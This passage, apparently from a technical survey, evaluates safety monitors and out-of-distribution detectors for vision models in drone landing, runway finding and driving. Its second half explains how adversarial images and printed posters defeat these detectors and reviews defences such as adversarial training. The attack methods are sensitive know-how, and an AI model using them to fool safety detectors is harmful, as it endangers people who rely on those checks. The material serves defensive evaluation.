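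The model can also be right by luck. If tape covers the lens while the landing pad is empty, the model correctly draws no boxes. A test that scores alarms only by whether the model made an error would count an alarm on that frame as a mistake. But an operator would want the alarm, because the model would miss the next person to walk onto the pad. The test images should therefore include people, or the test should count a frame as safe only if the model would find a person placed there.

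The critique is therefore convincing about how to measure a detector's benefit, but less convincing as a reason to drop input checks. Ferreira and colleagues, whose survey shares several authors with the critique, still want tests to cover every threat that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may catch errors under one threat and miss them under another.

A system can also use two scores, one for whether the image is OOD and one for whether the model's answer is likely to be right, and accept the answer only if both pass. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that this made image classifiers more reliable than a single score did. The OOD score helped noticeably when the foreign images were very different from the normal ones, but added little when they were similar. One of the paper's two measures, DS-F1, uses the pair of thresholds that works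 best on the test images, so a team that has to fix its thresholds in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures for this kind of test. In the simplest version, each is a share of all test images:

- *Safety gain* is the share on which the model is wrong and the detector raises an alarm.
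- *Residual hazard* is the share on which the model is wrong and the detector stays silent.
- *Availability cost* is the share on which the model is right and the detector raises an alarm.

Here are ten invented images from the landing pad.

| Image | Model | Detector | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, noon | Right | Passes | None |
| One person, light cloud | Right | Passes | None |
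| One person, long shadows | Right | Passes | None |
| Three people, overcast | Right | Passes | None |
| Two people, thin fog | Right | Alarm | Availability cost |
| One person, sun glare on wet concrete | Right | Alarm | Availability cost |
| One person, first snow | Right | Alarm | Availability cost |
| One person, dusk | Wrong | Alarm | Safety gain |
| Two people, tape over the lens | Wrong | Alarm | Safety gain |
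| One person crouching, noon | Wrong | Passes | Residual hazard |

The safety gain is 0.2, the residual hazard is 0.1 and the availability cost is 0.3. The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, here 0.3. The safety gain and the availability cost add up to the share of images refused, here 0.5.

A detector can achieve a positive safety gain without any skill. Refusing half the images by tossing a coin would catch half the errors on average, for a safety gain of 0.15. In general:

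safety gain from random refusal = share of images refused × model's error rate

The toy detector's 0.2 is only slightly better than 0.15. The same comparison is easy to make from published figures. In one experiment, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues tested two detectors with a classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures, using altered brightness as the threat. One detector used the classifier's own features. It refused 22.8% of the images and had a safety gain of 0.074, the same as refusing that share at random would achieve, given the classifier's error rate of 32.5%. The other detector used an autoencoder's features. Its safety gain was 0.184, slightly above the 0.158 expected from random refusal, but it refused almost half the images.

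### From single images to accidents

Counting images treats every error as equally serious, although missing a person on the pad is far worse than drawing a false box. The full definitions allow for this by using two estimates of what happens after each image, S for safety and M for progress with the task:

safety gain = average of S(model with detector) − S(model alone)

residual hazard = average of S(perfect model) − S(model with detector)

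availability cost = average of M(model alone) − M(model with detector)

The choice of S and M can reverse the conclusion about a detector. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that has to brake when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. Their monitor checked for low contrast and for boxes that appeared suddenly, and every alarm stopped the car. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. When they counted frames, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the pedestrian model's errors, with an availability cost of 0.065. When they counted accidents and driving time instead, it prevented only half the accidents, and the availability cost rose to 0.8.

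The car lost so much driving time because any alarm ended the run, even a false one near the start. A car that could resume after an alarm would lose less. Even so, the frame count did not reflect the lost time, and it also overstated the safety benefit.

False alarms can be dangerous. In another of their tests, a drone in an emergency had to choose a landing spot from an aerial image, and a monitor could reject spots as unsafe. If no acceptable spot remained, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored each spot separately, but about a third when they scored where the drone actually came down, because rejecting a good spot sometimes left only worse options.

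For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing monitors within the whole system. They cite work by Haq and colleagues in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on recorded images had missed. A simulator can also replay the same scene with and without the detector, which is rarely possible with real flights.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues applied the image-counting version of the measures to their runway-finding model, YOLOv5-n, a small object-detection network. They required a predicted box to overlap the true box by at least 70%, where the landing-pad team required 50% by the same measure. An image counted as an error if the model missed a runway or drew a false box. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 ordinary test images.

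They tested three monitors. The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside the landing cone. The OOD monitor rejected an image if any of the landing-pad team's four image measurements was extreme. The model-scope monitor checked whether the network's last-layer values for each box lay within the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

The first three columns of figures come from the experiment, and the last is calculated from the formula for random refusal. All four give percentages of the 2,212 images.

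| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain from random refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 7.0% |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 5.6% |
| OOD and model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 5.5% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

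The OOD monitor refused 19.1% of the images and caught errors on 4.1% of all images. Refusing the same number at random would have caught errors on about 3.9%, a difference of about five images that could easily be due to chance. On ordinary images, then, this detector had no measurable ability to pick out the model's errors. The model-scope monitor caught almost as many errors while refusing far fewer images that the model got right, and its safety gain was nearly twice the chance level.

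All three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, at an availability cost of 0.311, but they refused 41% of all images, and refusing that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The gains of the separate monitors nearly add up when combined, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But random monitors would show the same pattern. Three monitors that refused images at random, independently of each other and at the same rates as these, would have a combined safety gain of about 8.6%, compared with 10.1% if their separate gains were added.

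The OOD monitor also rejected surprisingly many images. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example cut-off for each measurement. Even with that cut-off at both ends of all four measurements, the monitor should reject at most 8% of images like those in the training set. It rejected about 18% of the images taken inside the landing cone, so aircraft outside the cone don't explain the excess. A more likely reason is that the training images show only 22 runways and the test images show 79 others, some with unfamiliar surfaces or surroundings. The beta curves may also fit the measurements poorly.

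### The same monitor on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues also ran the OOD and model-scope monitors on their artificially corrupted copies of the test images. The table shows the OOD monitor's results for some corruptions. "Frosted blur" imitates a view through frosted glass.

| Corruption | Model wrong | Safety gain | Availability cost | Safety gain from random refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
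| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 31.8% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 81.6% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 9.7% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| Mild frosted blur | 27.2% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 5.3% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 7.5% |
| Strong frosted blur | 40.7% | 28.4% | 43.3% | 29.2% |

With mild Gaussian noise, the monitor caught every error but also refused almost every image that the model got right. The residual hazard was zero, so that measure alone would make the monitor look perfect. With strong noise, the model was wrong on four out of five images, so refusing everything is much easier to justify.

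Frosted blur caused the opposite problem. At medium strength, the monitor missed about 85% of the errors, probably because frosted blur shuffles nearby pixels and leaves many sharp differences for the edge measurement to count.

Within each corruption, the monitor did about as well as random refusal, and sometimes slightly worse. All the images in a row of the table have the same fault, so the test only shows that the monitor can't separate the images the model will get wrong from the others in that row. The monitor could still be useful in operation, where ordinary and faulty images are mixed. Suppose 10% of the images have medium Gaussian noise, which made the model wrong 60% of the time and which the monitor always flagged, and the other 90% are ordinary. Using Dario and colleagues' rates, the monitor would refuse 27% of all images and have a safety gain of 9.7%, compared with 6.6% for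 random refusal. Almost all of this advantage comes from recognising the noisy images.

Dario and colleagues argue that a high refusal rate for corrupted images is acceptable because such images are rare. That seems reasonable for a broken camera, but less so for light fog at a site where fog is common and the model still works on three-quarters of the images. The rarity of corrupted images also doesn't justify refusing 19% of ordinary images. Dario and colleagues themselves conclude that these monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

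The model-scope monitor did not make up for the OOD monitor's weaknesses. In strong fog, it kept some of its advantage over random refusal, with a safety gain of 8.0% against 5.0%. With mild Gaussian noise, its safety gain was 3.9%, below the 4.9% expected by chance. Dario and colleagues suggest that disturbances that affect the model also affect a monitor that depends on the model's internal signals. This is a good reason to put an input check in front of the monitor.

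### Filtering unfamiliar streets

The runway experiment used four simple measurements, and a detector with richer features might do better. Keser and colleagues tested this with Grounding DINO features and a normalising flow, their strongest combination. They ranked the Indian street scenes by similarity to Cityscapes, then tested three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on only the most similar scenes. The table gives the mean intersection over union, in percent.

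| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most similar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most similar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most similar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

Keeping a random quarter of the images would leave the average roughly unchanged, so this result is better than chance. The improvement is consistent across three networks that the detector had no access to.

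But refusing three images in four raised the first network's score by only 5.8 points, and a system that accepted the remaining quarter would still be using a network that does badly on Indian streets. Mean accuracy, a second measure, improved less for the same network, from 62.8% to 65.2%, and fell slightly between the last two steps for the other two networks. The most similar images may also simply be easier, for example because they show wide, empty roads. A useful comparison would be the best possible result, which a team can get by ranking the images by their actual errors and keeping the quarter with the fewest.

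The filtering test also doesn't correspond to any practical alarm threshold. At the usual threshold, the detector flagged almost every Indian image, so the test measures how well the score ranks images that a working system would have rejected anyway. A test that mixed German and Indian scenes would be more relevant, and Keser and colleagues expect it to show a larger improvement.

### A test protocol

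These results suggest how a team could test its own detector. It should start by taking the test images from different flights or drives than all the other images, and from different places if the detector will work in more than one. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) found that driving models trained on drives through the test locations predicted road layouts that no camera could see. In one scene, models trained without that location turned too far left and went off the road, while those trained with it passed safely. Similarly, all the mapping methods in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) did much worse when the training and test areas didn't overlap.

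An anomaly detector can also memorise places, and a test at those places will then underestimate its false-alarm rate elsewhere. This is acceptable for a camera that will always watch the same pad, and testing on whole held-out days is enough. If a company wants to install the detector at ten pads, the test should use pads that supplied no reference or calibration images.

The next test imitates a condition that the team failed to anticipate. The team removes one weather state, such as snow, from the reference and calibration images, refits the detector and runs it on the snow flights, then repeats this for each other state. The worst outcome is that the detector accepts images from the removed state and the model fails on them. If the detector raises alarms but the model works well, the alarms only reduce availability. With 20 flights spread evenly over five weather states, each test has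 only four flights, so the results are rough. Even if the detector flags all four snow flights, it could still miss up to 53% of such flights (at 95% confidence).

Changing one condition at a time also shows which changes reduce the model's accuracy most. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) reports that the accuracy of driving models fell by 31% on average when the time changed from day to night, but by only 7% when dry weather changed to rain. Combined changes can reduce accuracy much more. In one case, it fell by 81% when the season changed from spring to summer and the time changed from day to night. After testing single conditions, the team should therefore test the combinations it considers most likely.

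The team should report false alarms and all three measures separately for each condition. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar plan for testing an object-detection system. The plan divides 8,090 driving images into seven groups by weather and time of day, adds 889 images of real fog, rain, sand and snow, and uses none of these images to make design choices. A team that sees a poor result at night can easily break this last rule, because it will want to adjust the night threshold and test again on the same flights.

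The test needs both real and synthetic examples of faults. Synthetic faults make it easy to increase the strength gradually and find where the detector starts to respond, but they can make the detector look better than it is, as Keser and colleagues' results for artificial and real rain suggest. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) fitted a flow to image-quality measurements from real American driving scenes, and the flow marked simulated images as different because their basic image properties differ from those of photographs. A test on simulated fog therefore needs simulated clear images for comparison. Without them, a detector that is only responding to the simulator may appear to detect fog.

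To test real faults, the team can fly the same route twice within a few minutes, once with a clean lens and once with a smeared one, so that little else changes. It should apply a new smear for each test, because 1,000 frames through one smear are still one example. If the detector catches all of 20 separately applied smears, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for missing conditions. With mannequins on the pad, the team can also check whether the model fails under each smear. Once the system is in operation, nobody knows the right answer for each frame, so Ferreira and colleagues recommend recording the data, labelling it later and repeating the evaluation periodically.

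Finally, the team should compare every safety gain with the gain from refusing frames at random, both within each condition and over the natural mix of conditions. It can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole flights many times and recomputing the difference each time. A detector that beats random refusal over the mix but not within any condition can recognise bad conditions but not the individual frames that the model gets wrong. If another sensor can measure those conditions, such as darkness, a simple operating limit may prevent just as many errors.

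## Why deliberately constructed images defeat these detectors

Holding back the snow flights tests a detector on weather that its builders didn't anticipate, but not on *constructed images*, which somebody has altered or staged to mislead the detector, the monitored model or both. In published tests, changes too small for most people to notice have defeated detectors based on pixels, network features, classifier confidence and text descriptions.

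The tests described so far assume that the source of the images doesn't react to the detector. Reference images show what the camera usually records at the place of use, and held-back flights show how often the detector is wrong on similar images. An adversary, however, picks the image after the team has fixed the network, the model of normal input and the threshold. Suppose a detector wrongly passes one in a million slightly altered versions of a smeared image. Such a version will almost never arise by chance, so the error hardly matters in ordinary use. But someone with a copy of the detector can search for one, and needs only one. The conformal p-value doesn't prevent this, because it only limits false alarms on images exchangeable with the calibration set.

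### What an adversary may want, know and change

An adversary may have any of three aims.

| Aim | Starting image | Result over the landing pad |
|---|---|---|
| Get an abnormal image accepted | View through a covered lens | No alarm and no boxes, so the aircraft lands without a working check |
| Get a normal image rejected | Clear view of an empty pad | An alarm stops the landing |
| Mislead the model without an alarm | Clear view of a person on the pad | The model draws no box and the detector stays silent |

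The second aim corresponds to the denial-of-service problem that Torens and colleagues raised for false detections of people. The third is probably the most dangerous, because the operator sees a clear picture and two systems that both indicate the pad is safe.

Researchers usually assume that the adversary has a complete copy of the model and the detector. This is the worst case, and assuming it avoids basing the defense on a secret that may leak. A weaker adversary has only a substitute model and hopes that images constructed to fool it also fool the real one. An even weaker adversary doesn't know that a detector exists.

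The adversary's changes also need a limit, since otherwise the adversary could replace the image with any other. The usual limit is a *perturbation budget*, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8. Other tests allow rotations, colour changes or printed objects.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

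One formula covers all three aims. Let x be the image, δ the change, f the monitored model, y the correct answer and s the anomaly score. L is the *loss*, which is large when the model's answer is far from y:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ s(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The adversary looks for the change, within the budget ε, that maximizes the model's error while keeping the anomaly score low. The weight λ sets how much the score matters compared with the error. Without the first term, the formula describes an attack that gets an abnormal image accepted. If λ is also negative, it describes an attack that gets a normal image rejected.

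Researchers usually solve this with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). They calculate how changing each pixel value would affect the objective, change all the values slightly in the direction that improves it, trim any change that exceeds the budget, and repeat.

Gursoy and Mansard (2026) show in *TriScore* how much λ matters. Their detector combines three signals from an image classifier: the energy of its outputs, how close its answer is to changing, and how stable the answer is when the image is flipped or cropped. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet pictures for each of four networks. The attack budget was 4/255, and the detector's threshold flagged 5% of normal images. The table gives the share of pictures that the classifier got wrong *and* the detector passed.

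| Network | λ = 0 (ignores the detector) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% |

On Swin-T, when the attack gives the detector no weight (λ = 0), only 16% of pictures both fool the classifier and pass the detector, so the detector looks useful. With a small weight, almost all pictures do both. A large weight, such as λ = 2, weakens the attack because most of the effort then goes into passing the detector. Testing only λ = 0 and λ = 2 would therefore badly underestimate the danger.

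*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar collapse for a score that measures how much a classifier's answer changes when the image changes slightly. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the score's AUROC was 0.73 against an attack that ignored it and 0.05 against one that took it into account, because the second attack made the altered images more stable than ordinary ones. However, this attack changed the classifier's answer less often as it put more weight on stability.

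### Results on undefended detectors

*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) altered OOD images until classifiers confidently assigned them to a chosen class, and also fooled a commercial content-moderation service. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that minimal changes to normal or OOD images fooled common detectors. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) studied six detectors and reported that attacks on the classifier and detector together succeeded close to 100% of the time in most cases.

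Several teams then proposed defences and reported progress. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argued that much of this progress came from weak tests. Some tests used budgets as small as 1/255, and others attacked only the classifier. For one defended system, the detector's AUROC was 0.81 under an attack on the classifier but 0.54 under an attack on the detector itself.

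They therefore attacked the detectors directly, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The normal images came from CIFAR-10. The table shows the AUROC for four detectors without special defences, averaged over eight sets of OOD images. OpenGAN trains a network to tell normal images from others, including generated ones.

| Detector | No changes | OOD images altered | Normal images altered | Both altered |
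|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.136 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, classifier confidence (MSP) | 0.975 | 0.172 | 0.448 | 0.002 |
| OpenGAN on features | 0.971 | 0.425 | 0.473 | 0.266 |
| OpenGAN on pixels | 0.818 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The Mahalanobis detector in the first row was almost perfect on unaltered images, but it did no better than guessing after the attack on OOD images. After the attack on normal images, it scored a random normal image as stranger than a random OOD image in 86% of pairs. With both sets altered, it ranked practically every pair wrongly. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that altering both sets effectively doubles the budget, so the first two attacks are the fairer test of a single adversary. Almost all the defended detectors they tried also did worse than guessing when both sets were altered.

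Altering normal images damaged the Mahalanobis distance more than altering OOD images did, while the reverse was true for classifier confidence, even though both scores used the same type of network. This is probably because a feature vector can leave the normal region in many directions but has to move in a particular direction to enter it, whereas classifiers are easy to make confident. A team worried mainly about diverted aircraft may therefore prefer a different score from a team worried about accepted faults.

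Later detectors have not solved the problem. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) compares its own defence with common scores, again using CIFAR-10 as the normal data. GEN measures how spread out the classifier's probabilities are, and ODIN adjusts the image slightly before measuring confidence. The table shows the AUROC.

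| Score | OOD altered, 2/255 | OOD altered, 4/255 | OOD altered, 8/255 | Normal altered, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| GEN | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| ODIN | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

A budget of only 2/255 brought all four scores close to chance. At 8/255, an altered OOD image scored as more normal than an ordinary image in at least 94% of random pairs.

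If an attack drives the AUROC close to zero, flagging low scores instead of high ones would catch the attacked images but miss ordinary OOD images. The adversary could then respond by stopping the attack earlier. An adversary can also defeat a typicality test by aiming for a typical score.

### Attacks that ignore the detector

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, compared 16 detectors on images constructed to fool only the classifier. They judged all 16 inadequate, even though this test is easier than one with images constructed to fool the detectors too. With ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-50 classifier and a PGD attack at 4/255, 12 of the 16 had an AUROC below 0.06.

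Detectors can fail this badly even against an attack that wasn't designed to fool them, because PGD makes the classifier confident in the wrong answer. Many detection scores treat confidence as a sign of a normal image, so the altered images score as more normal than unaltered ones.

The two detectors based on Mahalanobis distance did much better against PGD, with AUROCs of 0.9995 and 0.95. But the better one fell to 0.49 against DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's output. Its success against PGD is also weak evidence of robustness, given how Azizmalayeri and colleagues' direct attack affected the same kind of score.

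The attack settings matter too. Gursoy and Mansard tested 15 detectors on ten attacks that did not target the detectors, and found average AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.71, depending on the detector and the network. For the energy score with ResNet-50 and a PGD attack at 4/255, they report 0.49, while Lorenz and colleagues report 0.001. The two teams may have used different numbers of steps or different versions of the network. A buyer can therefore learn very little about how strong a test was from the description "tested against PGD at 4/255".

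### Altered images with normal statistics

Many detection methods assume that altered images produce unusual statistics somewhere in the network. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues tested this assumption in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (2022). They added a term to the attack that keeps the features of a whole batch of altered images close to those of natural images at every layer.

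A statistical test on 50 altered images always detected standard attacks. With the new attack, tests on batches of 100 images flagged at most 3% of batches at any layer, no more than they would flag by mistake. The classifier still misclassified 97% of the altered images. The perturbation budget was 0.03, just under 8/255.

Combining evidence over many frames works when each abnormal frame provides a little evidence, but an adversary who controls every frame can remove that evidence from the whole sequence. Checking several layers of the network isn't a reliable defense either.

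The same approach also hid natural kinds of shift. With a budget of 0.01, the share of photographed house numbers that a recent OOD detector accepted as CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 19% to 95%, which is also the share of normal images it accepted. In another test, a detector that had detected artificial snow in every batch of 100 pictures detected it in none after the attack, even in batches of 300.

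The attack was much weaker when the adversary had only a substitute model. The real classifier then misclassified 24% to 46% of the images, and tests at the most sensitive layer caught 84% to 99% of 100-image batches. Keeping the model secret therefore helped considerably in this experiment, although Kaya and colleagues expect their attack to be stronger when combined with better transfer methods.

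### Why small changes move the score so far

Most anomaly scores are smooth functions of the pixels. For a small change δ:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient, which measures how much the score responds to pixel value i. To lower the score, the adversary subtracts ε from each value with a positive gᵢ and adds ε to each value with a negative gᵢ. Each small change lowers the score, so together they reduce it by ε Σ|gᵢ|.

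Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel. If all n values matter equally, the chosen change moves the score by nε|g|, while random noise typically moves it by √n ε|g|. A landing-pad frame has 1280 × 960 × 3 = 3,686,400 values, so the chosen change is about 1,920 times as effective. For a CIFAR picture with 3,072 values, the ratio is about 55. Real gradients are uneven, which lowers these ratios, but a detector can still tolerate sensor noise and fail against a chosen change of the same size.

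Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, used this gradient to manipulate a Mahalanobis score. Normal images typically scored around 1,000 and OOD images around 2,800. A small change to a picture of an airplane, which counted as OOD, lowered its score from about 2,800 to about 600. Even a threshold strict enough to flag half of all normal images would have let it pass. Fort also found that detectors were harder to fool when they used lower-resolution images, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

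Feature vectors make detectors easier to fool because they discard information. A network that turns a landing-pad frame into 768 numbers has to give many different images nearly the same vector. If the network were linear, the image could change in at least 3,685,632 independent directions without affecting the vector. Real networks aren't linear, but a similar count applies to small changes around any one image.

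Discarding information also makes these networks useful, since a detector should ignore a painted line that shifts by a few pixels. But it lets visibly different images share a vector. In 2016, Sabour and colleagues described an attack that alters one image until its features match those of an unrelated image. Even an accurate density model of the vectors then receives an ordinary vector.

### Why simple image statistics miss the change

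Average brightness, one of the four simple image measurements that use no neural network, would not reveal the adversary's changes to a typical daytime frame either. Even if the adversary raised every pixel by the full 8 steps, average brightness would rise by only 8/255, or 0.031. The typical daytime frame in the earlier example would move from 0.60 to 0.63 at most, well within the daylight limits of 0.41 and 0.78. In practice, some pixels go up and others go down, so the average moves even less.

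The edge measurement is more sensitive. A common Laplace filter multiplies a pixel by four and subtracts its four neighbours. If the pixel rises by 8 and the neighbours fall by 8, the result changes by 64. The landing-pad team counted anything above 25 as an edge, so a fine-grained attack could create many false edges and cause an alarm. Mild Gaussian noise triggered Dario and colleagues' monitor on nearly every image. But an adversary who knows about the edge measurement can include it in the attack's optimisation or choose smoother changes, so it protects mainly against attacks that don't account for it.

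### Whether more in-domain data would help

Training the detector on 2,000 flights instead of 20 may not make it harder to fool, even though it would model normal input much more accurately. The support for this is mostly reasoning, with some indirect measurements.

Adding more varied images, such as ones taken at dusk, in rain or in glare, widens the region of feature vectors that the detector accepts, which gives an adversary more targets. Data from more flights under the *same* conditions might narrow this region by improving the estimate of its boundary, and would probably reduce false alarms, allowing a lower threshold. The adversary would then have to move the score further. However, the score of Fort's airplane picture went past the centre of the normal range, so the extra distance may not be much of an obstacle.

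The reference images also provide little information about how the detector behaves on inputs between them. With a budget of 8/255, an attack can set each pixel value to any of 17 levels, from 8 below the original to 8 above. For a landing-pad frame, the number of possible altered versions has about 4.5 million digits. No collection could cover more than a negligible share of these, and natural images provide little information about the rest because cameras almost never produce the precise patterns that an attack uses.

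Reference images improve the model of normal feature vectors but don't change the pretrained network. Even if a team had infinitely many normal images and knew the distribution of their vectors exactly, an attack that gives a smeared image the vector of a clean one would still work, because that vector is normal.

The closest measurements concern the network's training data. Fort tested how well detectors using large networks trained on very large, varied datasets could tell CIFAR-10 pictures from CIFAR-100 pictures. The table shows the AUROC before and after an attack with a budget of only 1/255.

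| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with text descriptions | 0.95 | Below 0.10 |
| Vision transformer, MSP | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Vision transformer, relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | 0.72 |

The relative version, which subtracts the distance to the normal images as a whole, resisted the attacks much better. CLIP did worst despite its huge training set, so broad training data didn't prevent these attacks. However, CLIP also used a different type of score, and the attacks covered only 128 pictures.

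Fort did not vary the number of reference images, so the claim that more in-domain data wouldn't help is an inference. A direct test would fit the same detector to data from 20, 60 and 200 flights, then attack each version with the same budget. If the change needed to fool the detector grew substantially with the number of flights, the argument above would be wrong, or at least too pessimistic.

### Driving scenes and physical objects

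Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR and ImageNet pictures, many of them only 32 pixels wide. Far fewer tests use driving scenes. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested three attacks on the cameras of simulated cars. The first blurred the image, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second imitated electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips. The third added faint patterns of "ghost" objects, changing each pixel by at most 4 or 8 steps. The attacker had no access to the driving model or the detector.

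One driving model normally scored 100 on a measure that combines distance completed and rules obeyed. Its score fell to 23 when every frame contained ghost objects within the 4-step limit, and to 5 with the 8-step limit. The exact figures are unreliable because they come from a single 1,130-metre route. A second driving model scored higher with some kinds of interference than with none.

An OOD method based on kernel PCA, which learns the main ways in which normal features vary, recognised every blurred image. But it put all the images with ghost objects in the same class as over 99% of the untouched images, so it couldn't tell them apart. A simple measure of sharpness also recognised the blur and missed the ghost objects. Neither failure required a knowledgeable attacker. This is consistent with the results on small pictures, where checks of this kind catch large, visible changes and miss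 those kept within a small limit.

Changing every pixel digitally requires access to the image between the camera and the detector. An attacker with that access could often do something simpler, such as replaying an old recording of an empty pad, which any detector that checks each image separately would accept. Encrypting and authenticating the camera's signal may therefore be a better defense against digital attacks than improving the anomaly score.

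An attacker using a printed object needs no such access. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) tested printed road posters in the physical world against a model that finds objects in three dimensions from camera images. On a public driving dataset, the posters worked best at 9 to 10 metres. At shorter distances the camera may not capture the whole poster, and at longer distances the poster covers too little of the image. The experiments tested the monitored model, so they don't show whether a separate detector would have flagged the posters. A poster might be easier to detect than a faint digital change because it is visible and can be quite large, but no perturbation budget limits its colours.

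There is some evidence that detectors are also vulnerable to larger changes. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searched for the most misleading versions of OOD images using several kinds of change, including affine changes such as shifting and rotating. All ten strong detectors tested performed notably worse under more than one kind of change, and some tended to accept any image of a certain colour. This could matter at a landing pad, where most normal images are largely grey, but the experiment didn't use aerial images. It is therefore plausible that a physical object placed in view of a drone's camera could deceive an OOD detector, but the size of the risk is unknown.

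## Defences against constructed images and how far they hold

Defences against constructed images are meant to make the anomaly score harder to move. The best-tested one is to train the network on altered images. Others involve scoring many noisy copies of an image, or proving a limit on how far any change up to a set size can move the score. All of them make attacks less effective, but they usually make ordinary detection somewhat worse.

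### Training on altered images

*Adversarial training* runs an attack on each training image and then teaches the network the right answer for the result. ALOE, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed, does this for normal images x with class y and for *outliers* u, which are sample images of other things:

minimise average of max L(f(x + δ), y) + λ × average of max L(f(u + δ), uniform)

Each maximum covers all changes δ within the budget, and a few steps of PGD approximate it. A "uniform" answer assigns every class the same probability. The network therefore learns to give confident answers for normal images and near-uniform probabilities for outliers, even after an attack. With ten attack steps per image, training takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

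Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, use a two-dimensional example to explain why both kinds of image need altering. They trained small networks on two square regions of normal points and two of outliers. A small shift could still make some outliers look normal when only the normal points were altered during training, and could still make normal points look abnormal when only the outliers were altered. Only the network trained on altered points of both kinds resisted both attacks.

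Azizmalayeri and colleagues found the same problem with real images when they compared methods. ATOM, an earlier method, alters only the outliers during training. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its AUROC was 0.983 without an attack, 0.156 with the normal images altered by up to 8/255, and 0.067 with both the normal images and the outliers altered. Their own method, ATD, scored 0.943, 0.837 and 0.693 in the same three conditions.

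ATD uses the features of a classifier that has already had adversarial training. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the features of altered normal images from those of altered outliers, which were photographs of food. They also trained it to reject feature vectors from a generator, which is itself trained to produce vectors that the discriminator accepts. When they replaced the robust classifier with an ordinary one, the AUROC with both sets of images altered fell from 0.693 to 0.029. A team that adds a robust check to an ordinary pretrained network may therefore get almost no protection.

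HALO trains a single network and separates ordinary performance from stability:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β max KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + η [KL(f(u), uniform) + β max KL(f(u), f(u + δ))]

KL measures how much two answers differ. The terms with β penalise any change in the answer under attack, so a larger β makes the answer more stable but lowers ordinary accuracy. A further term, omitted here, keeps the network sensitive to changes much larger than the budget.

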